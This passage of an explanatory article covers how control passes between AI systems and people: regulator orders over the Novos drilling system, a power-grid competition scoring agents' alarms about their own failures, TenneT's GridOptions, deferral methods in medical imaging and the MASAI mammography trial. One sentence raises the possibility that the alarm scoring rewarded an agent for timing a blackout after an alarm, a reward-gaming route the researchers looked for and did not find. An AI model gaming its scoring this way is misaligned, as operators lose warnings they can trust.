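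An earlier case suggests that this can take years. Havtil audited Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, in spring 2022 and ordered it that June to draw up criteria for Novos, then in use on five installations. Meetings and requests for documents followed. In September 2025, according to Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025), the company confirmed that it had put Novos on several more rigs and planned to continue. It still rated the system as "ready for first use", and the qualification had not advanced since the 2022 audit. Havtil called this a serious breach and issued a second order on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the one to Vår Energi. Equinor had until 1 June 2026 to comply, and may not put Novos on more rigs until it has shown that the system can meet the requirements. The order does not require it to switch off Novos where it is already running.

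## Power grids: warning the operator before the AI fails

On an automated rig, the driller has to notice the software's bad decisions. Power grid researchers have tried to make the software detect its own. In a 2021 competition, AI programs ran a simulated grid and had to predict their own failures early enough for an operator to step in, without using up the operator's attention on false alarms.

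### One lost line

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations and wind farms to the regions that use it. Its lines meet at substations, and operators in a control centre watch the network day and night. One of their main tasks is to keep every line below its thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. An overheated line sags towards the ground and can damage other equipment, so disconnecting it is often less harmful than leaving it in service.

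Operators cannot send electricity down a chosen path, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. When a line disconnects, its power spreads over the remaining lines according to the laws of physics and may overload them. If those lines then disconnect as well, the failure can cascade into a blackout.

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 units. If each carries 50 and one fails, the other carries 100, which is its limit. If each carries 60, neither is overloaded, but a failure would put 120 on the remaining line. Operators apply this threshold with judgement. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based partly on observations at the Dutch grid operator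 TenneT, reports that they sometimes knowingly allow the second situation for a while, with more leeway for overhead lines, which the air cools, than for buried cables.

Operators can relieve a crowded power line by changing the connections inside a substation, which reroutes the power and costs almost nothing. They can also pay power stations to produce more or less, which is expensive. Choosing the right connections is hard because there are so many combinations. The competition's grid had only 36 substations but more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

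### The 2021 competition

The French grid operator RTE launched the competition series "Learning to run a power network" in 2019. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the edition that added warnings. They expected operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted an assistant that could tell the operator when to take over. An assistant can do this passively, by showing a confidence figure beside each suggestion, but then the operator has to keep watching the figures. The competition required active warnings, which could in principle spare operators the constant monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

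The competition attracted 100 participants. Each entry was an agent, a program that observed the grid every five minutes and could act on it. The final test had 24 week-long scenarios. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. About once a day, at random times, an "opponent" program cut one of ten lines for two to eight hours. The agent could simulate an action before taking it, but it could not foresee these attacks, and future supply and demand were uncertain. It failed the scenario as soon as any customers lost power. Running the grid counted for 70% of the final score and the alarms for 30%.

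### Attention as a budget

Each alarm named one of three areas of the grid and cost one unit of the operator's attention. Attention recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to a cap of 3. If *α* is the attention available, then after each five-minute step it becomes

*α* − 1 if the agent sent an alarm, and otherwise *α* + 1.5/288, up to 3.

An agent needed at least one unit of its alarm budget to send an alarm, and one unit took 16 hours to recover. If an agent with a full budget sends alarms at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m., it cannot send another until about 4 a.m., so it cannot warn the operator of a grid collapse at midnight.

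Because of the cap, an agent cannot save up more than two days' worth of attention, so it gains nothing by staying silent once the budget is full. A well-designed agent should therefore send an alarm on weaker evidence when it has three units than when it has one.

An agent that got through the week received the full alarm score of 100, however many alarms it had sent. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. For a blackout with a valid alarm, the score depended on the timing. Marot and colleagues set the ideal at 35 minutes before the blackout, to give the operator time to study the problem and decide what to do. Alarms less than 10 minutes ahead didn't count because they came too late for that, and alarms more than an hour ahead didn't count because they considered them too unselective. Naming the wrong area cut the score by a third, and if several alarms were valid, only the best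 one counted.

An alarm sent 20 minutes, or four steps, before a blackout is 15 minutes away from the ideal time, and the window extends 25 minutes on either side of that time. The formula printed in the paper is linear and gives this alarm a score of 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40 for the right area. But the paper's results fit a squared term, which gives 100 × (1 − (15/25)²) = 64 for the right area, or 42.7 for the wrong one. The table compares both versions with every score the two best agents received for a valid alarm.

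| Minutes ahead | Printed formula, right area | Squared term, right area | Squared term, wrong area | Scores in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 40 | 64 | 42.7 | 42.7 (twice) |
| 35 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 and 100 |
| 40 | 80 | 96 | 64 | 64 (twice) |
| 45 | 60 | 84 | 56 | 56 (twice) |

The journal version, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), has the same formula and scores. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, from the simulator used in the competition, also squares the term. That code calculates a reward for training agents, and it halves the score for a wrong area. The squared version penalizes small timing errors less, which seems sensible because nobody can predict a blackout to the minute.

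### What the best agents did

The two best agents, entered as Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly, the winner, gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina did so in four. With so few failures, a difference of one does not show that Xd_silly was better at warning.

The agent raised an alarm before each of the other seven failures. In six of them, its best alarm came exactly 10 minutes before the blackout, which the scoring rules treated as too late, and in the seventh it came 75 minutes before. If the rules had accepted 10 minutes, the winner would have had a valid alarm in all eight failures and the runner-up in seven. Much of the result therefore depends on whether a person can do anything useful in 10 minutes, which the competition could not test.

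The late alarms often followed an attack on an important high-voltage line, probably because of the simulator's timing. If an attack overloads a line and the line disconnects 15 minutes later, an agent that waits for the overload cannot give 35 minutes' notice. It has to warn before the attack, on the grounds that the grid could not withstand one.

The agents were worse at locating the problem than at timing it. Under the squared formula, eight of the nine valid alarms received the reduced score for the area. Some of those eight may have named several areas rather than a single wrong one, since RTE's training code gives no credit for location in either case. An operator who acted on them would have had little reliable guidance on where to look.

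Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the collapse, but they had run out of alarm budget. Marot and colleagues think the agents would otherwise have sent another alarm later.

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up relied more on rules, such as whether a line was overloaded or out of service, together with a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. It sent 0.78 alarms a day, compared with the winner's 0.63. Both rates are well below the 1.5 a day that the budget could sustain, but alarms tend to cluster when the grid is in trouble. The runner-up had less than one unit of its alarm budget left 10% of the time, and the winner 1.5% of the time.

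One scenario shows the possible effect of this difference. The runner-up sent an alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, which was too early to count, and then didn't have enough budget to send another. It made a long series of switching actions, apparently without a plan, and the grid blacked out on the third day. The winner got through the same episode with four actions and kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week. It still had enough budget for an alarm, which it sent 20 minutes before the blackout, but its score of 42.7 implies that it did not identify the right area.

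### Why a skilled agent is harder to predict

The first simple rule that Marot and colleagues tested sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They combined it with a passive agent that never acted and a skilled agent that simulated many possible actions before choosing one. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave valid alarms for 14 of the passive agent's failures but only 10 of the skilled agent's.

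With the passive agent, the rule only has to predict the grid. If one line is out and another is overloaded, a blackout is almost certain because nothing will relieve the overload. A skilled agent may clear the same overload within minutes. If it clears nine out of ten, nine out of ten alarms are unnecessary, and three of those in one afternoon use up the budget. The remaining failures are also harder to predict, because the skilled agent has already dealt with the simple ones.

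The second rule added a forecast. It simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack and sent an alarm if a loss would cause a serious overload, unless it had sent one recently. This raised the number of valid alarms from 14 to 21 for the passive agent, but only from 10 to 13 for the skilled one. The forecast helps with timing because it does not wait for the attack, but it still does not predict whether the skilled agent could fix the overload.

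A system that warns when a skilled agent may fail must therefore model the agent's abilities as well as the grid's condition. Marot and colleagues suggest learning such alarms from data. One difficulty is that some agents test their actions in simulation and choose those predicted to work. If the simulation is wrong, such an agent may choose badly and raise no alarm. The drilling software had a similar weakness with its friction estimates.

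The second rule also faces a practical objection. TenneT's operators sometimes accept a breach of the N-1 rule for a while, so an alarm for every predicted breach would often warn them about a risk they had already decided to take.

### An operator who was a formula

No human took over during the competition. The agent carried on after an alarm, and the score depended on when the blackout came. The competition therefore tested whether agents could recognise that they were about to fail (a high *p* in the expected-loss rule). It did not measure *q*, the chance that the operator would fail too. An operator warned 35 minutes ahead might prevent the blackout, or might find that no solution exists.

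The 35-minute timing was also an assumption. Marot and colleagues give a reason for it but do not derive it from measurements of operators, and they note that later competitions might change it. It is much longer than the tens of seconds that an automated rig may give a driller, but some remedies on a real grid depend on people outside the control room. Koster saw operators ask a power company to reduce a plant's output and wait for its answer. When congestion is developing, operators can ask producers to cut output in return for payment, but they can order a cut only in an emergency. They may therefore still have to negotiate when an early warning reaches them.

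Unlike a confidence threshold, the attention budget reflects the fact that each alarm makes the next one harder to deal with. (The remote staff who help driverless taxis have the same problem when several cars call at once.) But it is a crude model of a person, because every alarm uses one unit, whether it is right or wrong and whether the operator is idle or already handling another fault. The budget also omits effects on trust. Marot and colleagues write that irrelevant warnings damage the relationship between operator and agent, and that an unannounced failure damages it badly.

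The penalty for naming the wrong area is probably too small. An alarm at the ideal time in the wrong area scores 66.7, compared with −200 for no valid alarm. That score is reasonable if the operator quickly sees where the trouble is, but much too high if the operator spends 20 minutes studying the wrong third of the grid.

A real operator might also pay less attention between alarms. One aim was to relieve people of constant supervision, but in three of the winner's eight failures, its only warning within the last hour came too late. In those cases, someone who relied on its alarms would have had 10 minutes to understand the grid and act.

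The scoring could also have encouraged an agent in serious trouble to raise an alarm and then let the grid fail at the right time, because a blackout after a perfectly timed alarm earned the same alarm score as no blackout. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the failures of the two best agents and found none.

### Alerts about particular lines

The competitions continued until 2023, and the type of warning changed in the last year. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by a company that took part, describes a contest on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. The agent had to send an alert when it might be unable to cope with the loss of a line in the next hour. Because the alert was about a loss that could happen, the agent no longer had to guess when an attack would come.

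The rewards also differed. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* checks whether the agent sent an alert for the line the opponent cut and whether the grid survived the following hour. By default, if the grid survives, the agent receives 1 point if it sent no alert and −1 if it sent one. If the grid fails, the agent receives 2 points if it sent an alert and −10 if it didn't.

These numbers imply that an alert is worth more than silence if *f*, the agent's chance of losing the grid within an hour of an attack, is above 1/7, or about 14%. An alert earns 2*f* − (1 − *f*) = 3*f* − 1 points on average, and silence earns (1 − *f*) − 10*f* = 1 − 11*f*. In 2021 an unnecessary alarm lost the agent no points directly, but it used up attention that the agent might need later. The newer reward subtracts a point for each needless alert, much like the cost *c* in the expected-loss rule. The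 designers still chose this penalty themselves, and nobody derived it from the harm an interruption does in a real control room.

Requiring the agent to keep the grid running for an hour after losing a line is probably the better idea. That gives the operator time to work out what to do, as a safe state does. The agent then needs to warn in advance only about lines whose loss would leave the operator less than an hour.

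Artelys reports that its own agent came first on the final leaderboard. It scored 61.13 points for its alerts, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two agents. These are points on the competition's scale, not percentages of failures predicted. Artelys's agent won because of its alert score, since the runner-up ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable energy.

Artelys also tested its agent on a more realistic simulator than the one it had trained on. The agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. The score did not include the alerts, so the test does not show whether the warnings remained reliable on an unfamiliar grid, where an agent may misjudge its own abilities.

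Later research has produced stronger agents. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report an agent that survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week test period on a small grid with 14 substations, compared with 10.5% for an agent that did nothing. Better agents reduce the need for hand-overs, but the tests with simple rules suggest that their remaining failures are harder to predict.

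Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, worked on making an agent easier to inspect. They trained a neural network to run a grid of the same size, then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate it. The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the network. An engineer can read the tree's rules, which could help someone who has to take over. But in one of the episodes it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that a real system would need to detect uncertainty and operate conservatively when its input is unfamiliar.

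### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

GridOptions, the AI tool that TenneT actually introduced, never controls the grid, so it avoids sudden hand-overs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes its first version, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations.

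Operators use the software in the evening to prepare for the next day. It calculates how power would flow under a very large number of switching arrangements, including after the loss of a component. It then looks for strategies that specify the arrangement for every part of the day. It weighs several aims, such as lower loads on the lines and fewer switching actions, and offers a range of strategies rather than a single best one. The operator compares them on a dashboard and chooses one, possibly using information that the software did not have.

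Relatively simple strategies could often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion for several hours. This is an early estimate, as Viebahn and colleagues promised a separate, more detailed analysis of many congested days. It measures the quality of the proposed strategies, not whether operators made better decisions with them.

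The full method can produce 20 to 30 strategies for a single day. The team found that a new set every day could overload the operators, who have to understand each new strategy thoroughly before they can use it. The calculations also took too long. The first version that operators used therefore had a fixed shortlist, which the team planned to update about once a month after discussing new strategies with them. TenneT limited the suggestions to what operators could absorb by consulting them, instead of assigning each suggestion a penalty.

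Faster software would solve only part of this problem. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which an AI agent suggests switching actions in less than a second and the operator makes the final choice. This saves time if the operator recognises the suggestion, but otherwise most of the delay is the time the operator needs to understand it.

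Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options makes better use of their expertise than giving them a single recommendation, which they can only accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust. This is plausible because people who see a long series of single recommendations may approve nearly all of them. But some of the researchers work for TenneT or RTE, and they present the benefit as a feature of the design and give no measurement of how operators behaved.

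Choosing a plan the evening before is a partial intervention with hours to spare, and it needs no confidence threshold because a person decides every time. But the plan depends on a forecast, and when the forecast is wrong, the operator has to improvise. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents newer algorithms from TenneT and Artelys that also plan for the following day, so they depend on a forecast too.

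### When the forecast is wrong

Koster observed eight operators in a TenneT control room during two half shifts. Several congestion events occurred, at least one of which had not appeared in the forecast. Operators often consulted forecasts, but these updated slowly and did not always match the state of the grid. The operators compensated with manual checks and extra calculations, using information scattered over many screens. According to Koster, the GridOptions software still only gave operators advice and did not let them work out a solution together with it.

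This study only observed people at work, so it cannot establish whether operators do better with AI advice or how they would respond to an alarm from a failing agent. It does show that the operator in the competition's formula had an unusually simple job, because the real operators also coordinated maintenance, answered alarms and talked to power companies. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, reviewed similar switching tools and found they were still confined to test environments or limited support in control rooms. It also judged their user interfaces underdeveloped for control-room use.

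One of Koster's suggestions is software that continuously compares the forecast with live measurements and alerts the operator when they diverge. This would be much easier to build than an agent that predicts its own failures. Flight 447's computers detected their fault in a similar way. For a tool that plans a day ahead, a growing gap between forecast and measurement is direct evidence that the plan may no longer fit, and the gap could appear well before any line is overloaded.

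## Medical images: which cases go to a doctor

TenneT's operators can make every decision themselves because they plan one grid and have an evening to do it. A breast-screening programme may take tens of thousands of scans a year, nearly all of them normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. An AI system that passed every scan to a doctor would save no work. But a scan does not change while it waits, so the doctor faces none of the time pressure of a pilot or a driller. The hard part is choosing which cases the model handles itself and which it passes to a person, a choice known as deferral.

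### A confidence threshold

The oldest method uses only the model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it declines to answer. In this "reject option", a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case on costs a fixed amount *c*. A model that is right with probability *s* loses 1 − *s* on average by answering, so it should answer only if

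1 − *s* ≤ *c*, which is the same as *s* ≥ 1 − *c*.

If a hospital considers a wrong diagnosis 20 times as bad as having a doctor read the scan, then *c* is 0.05 and the model should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. A hospital can also base the confidence threshold on its staffing. If its doctors have time to read a tenth of the scans, it sets the threshold so that a tenth fall below it.

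This is the expected-loss rule with the expected loss from the doctor's errors treated as a constant. That is reasonable if the doctor is nearly always right or errs equally often on every kind of scan, but usually neither is true.

### Modelling the doctor as well

Learning to defer adds an estimate of where the doctor is likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag write the quantity to minimise as

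*L* = E[ 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) · 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) · 1(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

Here *x* is the scan, *y* the true diagnosis, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the doctor's. The function *r*, known as the rejector, is 0 if the model decides and 1 if the doctor does. Each 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E stands for the average over all cases. *L* is therefore the share of cases in which whoever made the decision got it wrong. It is smallest if the system defers whenever

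P(the doctor is right, given *x*) ≥ the model's probability for its best answer.

If the doctor's time has a cost, the doctor's advantage has to exceed that cost.

Suppose a clinic has 100 scans of type A, on which the model is 90% confident and the doctor is right 97% of the time. It also has 100 of type B, on which the model is 70% confident and the doctor is right 60% of the time. Suppose too that the model is calibrated and the doctor's time costs the clinic nothing.

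| Rule | Type A | Type B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60% | Model | Model | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Threshold of 80% | Model | Doctor | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Threshold of 95% | Doctor | Doctor | 3 + 40 = 43 |
| Learning to defer | Doctor | Model | 3 + 30 = 33 |

No threshold can produce the last row, because any threshold high enough to defer the type A scans also defers the type B scans. The 80% threshold is worse than never deferring. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also argues that the best rule for software agents does not always defer when the model is most uncertain.

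A doctor may do better on type A because she has information that the model lacks, such as the patient's symptoms. Type B could be a pattern too faint for people to see reliably. Similarly, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the late stage of liver scarring, while the model was better at the early stages. A system that divided the cases between them needed 73.7% to 92.0% fewer assessments by radiologists.

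To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass to the doctor" as one more possible answer beside the diagnoses. For each training scan, the penalty is

−log *p*(*y*) − 1(*m* = *y*) · log *p*(defer)

where *p* is the weight the model puts on each answer, and the weights add up to 1. The model lowers its penalty by putting weight on the true diagnosis and, if the doctor got that scan right, on deferral. With enough data, the weights settle at values that reproduce the ideal rule. For a type A scan, they are 0.90/1.97 = 0.46 for the best diagnosis and 0.97/1.97 = 0.49 for deferral, so the scan goes to the doctor. For type B, they are 0.70/1.60 = 0.44 and 0.60/1.60 = 0.38, so the model answers.

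Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, a classifier too simple to fit both, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the rejector, it can concentrate on the smaller group and pass the rest to the expert. In a clinic, this would leave most of the reading to the doctor, so it would suit a hospital that wants fewer errors more than one that is short of staff.

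The method needs each doctor's answers as well as the true diagnoses, and it learns the habits of those particular doctors. If they leave, the rejector may be wrong about their successors.

Google DeepMind's CoDoC was an early and simpler system of this kind. It took the confidence scores of an existing AI model and learned the range of scores in which a case should go to clinicians. On data from a British breast-screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading by radiologists and missed the same share of cancers. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. CoDoC is now mainly of historical interest because a randomised trial has since tested a different way of dividing the work.

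### Sets of possible answers

In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of answers that is very likely to include the right one. In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) use the size of this set to decide which cases go to a person. The system accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set, and hands over the case if the set contains several answers or none.

To build the sets, the designer needs scans with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them. The designer scores each scan by how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

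The guarantee is

P(the true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the error rate that the designer chose, here 0.1. It holds even for a poor model, whose sets will simply be larger. The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new scan and the 99 old ones could have arrived in any order with equal probability. In that case, the new scan's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

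Suppose the model gives one chest X-ray a 93% chance of being normal, 5% of showing pneumonia and 2% of showing a tumour. The set contains only "normal", so the model decides. For another X-ray, the figures are 55%, 35% and 10%. The set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", so a doctor sees the case. The 10% chance of a tumour is too small to be included, because the method counts every kind of error equally. A hospital that is more worried about tumours has to adjust the scores or the error rate to reflect that.

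The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the model doesn't defer. Suppose there are just two possible diagnoses, *α* is 0.05, and the model receives 1,000 scans. On average, at most 50 sets will omit the correct diagnosis. A set containing both diagnoses can't omit it, so all the errors fall among the scans that the model doesn't defer. If it defers 400, the error rate on the other 600 could be as high as 8.3%. The average can also hide failures on rare diseases. If 3% of patients have glaucoma, a system that answered "healthy" every time would meet a 95% guarantee while missing every case of glaucoma. Calibrating separately on patients with and without the disease would prevent this, but it requires enough scans of each group.

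The size of the set, like a threshold, depends only on the model. Bary and colleagues bring in the experts afterwards, by sending each deferred case to the person with the best record at telling the remaining answers apart. When experts join or leave, the hospital does not have to retrain anything, though it needs a record for each new person. On two collections of everyday photographs, the method was more accurate than either the model alone or the best expert, by up to 0.62 percentage points on one and 1.05 on the other. These gains were small, and the models were already more than 92% accurate. The main experiment assumed detailed knowledge of each person's past mistakes, and none of the images were medical.

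### Different cameras and different patients

A model may receive unfamiliar inputs when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve other patients. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether deferral still works in these conditions. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and compared two methods that learn when to defer with five that estimate uncertainty and defer when it passes a threshold. A good method defers the images the model would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more.

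On ordinary test images, both learned methods did well when they deferred few images, but accuracy fell once one deferred roughly 15% of images and the other roughly 40%. Tiny changes in the penalty for deferring greatly changed how many images they deferred. One of the methods had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them. Three of the uncertainty methods worked as intended, including SWAG, which draws ten slightly different versions of a trained network and measures how much their outputs vary. Another, MC dropout, got steadily worse as it deferred more.

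Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference to most of the methods. With noise, one learned method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got wrong. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the other learned method defer less, when it should have deferred more. Only SWAG and one other uncertainty method still worked as expected on noisy images, and the second produced uncertainties so small that a clinic would struggle to set a threshold on them.

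The most realistic test used photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data. None of the models classified these acceptably, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on them. This is probably the study's most important result for a hospital, because deferral can remove a minority of errors but can't make a failing model usable. The hospital has to detect such a failure by checking a sample of the model's answers against confirmed diagnoses.

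The comparison is limited evidence against learning to defer, because both learned methods applied a fixed penalty for deferral and used no doctors' answers in training. They therefore lacked the estimate of the doctor's accuracy that gave learning to defer its advantage in the example above, and were closer to a reject option learned by the network. Wundram and Baumgartner also measured accuracy only on the images the model kept, not how accurately a doctor would have read the rest. They note that they tested only two learned methods, on one dataset.

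Some earlier work suggests combining the two approaches. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave a learned deferral system information about the model's uncertainty. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without that information, and scored the same on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, the method that learned the shortcut in the glaucoma study also comes from this paper, so its success on one dataset did not carry over to the other.

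Two papers from 2026 try to make the rejector more cautious. A badly fitted rejector can ruin the whole arrangement, so Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to it, which lets it output "defer", "don't defer" or "either". A clinic could treat "either" as a reason to have both the model and a doctor look at the image. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks ranging from images to hate speech. However, conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, and a new camera breaks that assumption, so the rejector's uncertainty estimate could be wrong when the hospital most needs it.

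Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral rule is enough when conditions change. Their systems estimate epistemic uncertainty and use it to switch between deferral policies, while taking account of how many cases the human experts can handle. The systems detected fraud better than existing methods. This seems the more promising approach for hospitals because it allows for a rule becoming unsuitable. It still needs to be tested on medical images, since a new scanner may change the data in quite different ways than criminals do when they adapt.

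### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real patients comes from a simpler design, in which a doctor reads every scan and the AI decides only whether a second doctor should read it too. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

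*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The radiologists could see the risk scores. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to look at the unmarked image first. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were told to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score got standard double reading.

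In this trial, a scan gets a second opinion when the predicted risk of cancer is high, not when the AI is uncertain. A scan can score 10 because the software is almost certain that it shows a tumour. This makes sense because a second opinion is most useful when there is likely to be a cancer that the first reader could miss. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, analyses the first 80,000 women and shows how unevenly the cancers were spread.

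| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

In the lowest group, a radiologist had to read about 5,000 examinations to find one cancer, so a second reader could add very little there. But the table counts only detected cancers, and the radiologists knew the scores, so they may have searched harder where the score was high.

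In the full trial, the AI group needed 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2%. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction in the first 80,000 women alone saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the detection rate is 9% to 51%. The number of false positives was nearly the same, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

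A higher detection rate does not always benefit patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm them. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were "in situ" cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and carry more risk of unnecessary treatment. About half of those 23 were of the most aggressive grade, and none were of the lowest.

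MASAI tested the triage together with the marks and scores, so it cannot separate their effects. The reduced workload clearly comes from the triage. The additional cancers detected may be due mostly to the marks, since dropping the second reader would not by itself find more tumours. A hospital that copied only the triage might save as much work without detecting more cancers.

Other prospective trials have used AI differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) discusses MASAI alongside ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the number of cancers detected stayed about the same. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, radiologists working without a second reader found 13.8% more cancers when they had AI support. The review calculates a combined figure for the three trials but advises against using it, because they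 were designed to answer different questions.

### Cancers found between screenings

The trial's most important measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear after a normal result. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew too fast or were impossible to see. If dropping the second reader had caused many cancers to be missed, the number of interval cancers should have increased.

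Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93 and presents this as fewer missed cancers. The trial doesn't quite establish that, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the result rules out anything larger. AI-supported screening was therefore not appreciably worse on this measure, and it required 44% less reading.

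Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). The remaining 82 and 93 were interval cancers. Sensitivity makes the AI group's results look better than the interval cancers do because it counts every additional cancer found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of those but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and a few perhaps never. Finding them earlier may still spare women harsher treatment, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), but the trial has not measured deaths.

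The mammograms all came from one brand of machine and were read at one Swedish unit, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one AI product. Because the AI in the glaucoma study failed with an unfamiliar camera, a hospital with different equipment should test the screening software on its own scans before using it. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

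### Whether the doctor catches the error

Every method so far assumes that a doctor who sees a case can correct the AI. MASAI gives some support for this, because its radiologists clearly did not just accept the software's flags. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the software placed in the highest-risk 1%, even though they had instructions to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the first 80,000 women, 72% of those they recalled from this group had cancer.

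Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would reduce missed tumours. They were trying to use automation bias rather than remove it. They also warn that if trials show the AI to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much.

When the software wrongly flags a scan, the radiologist can catch the error more easily because there is a particular finding to examine and reject. When it gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, nothing draws attention to the mistake. The only reader knows that the score is low and may have seen thousands of normal scans since the last tumour. The interval cancers in MASAI suggest that this did not cause great harm there, but the AI worked well throughout that trial.

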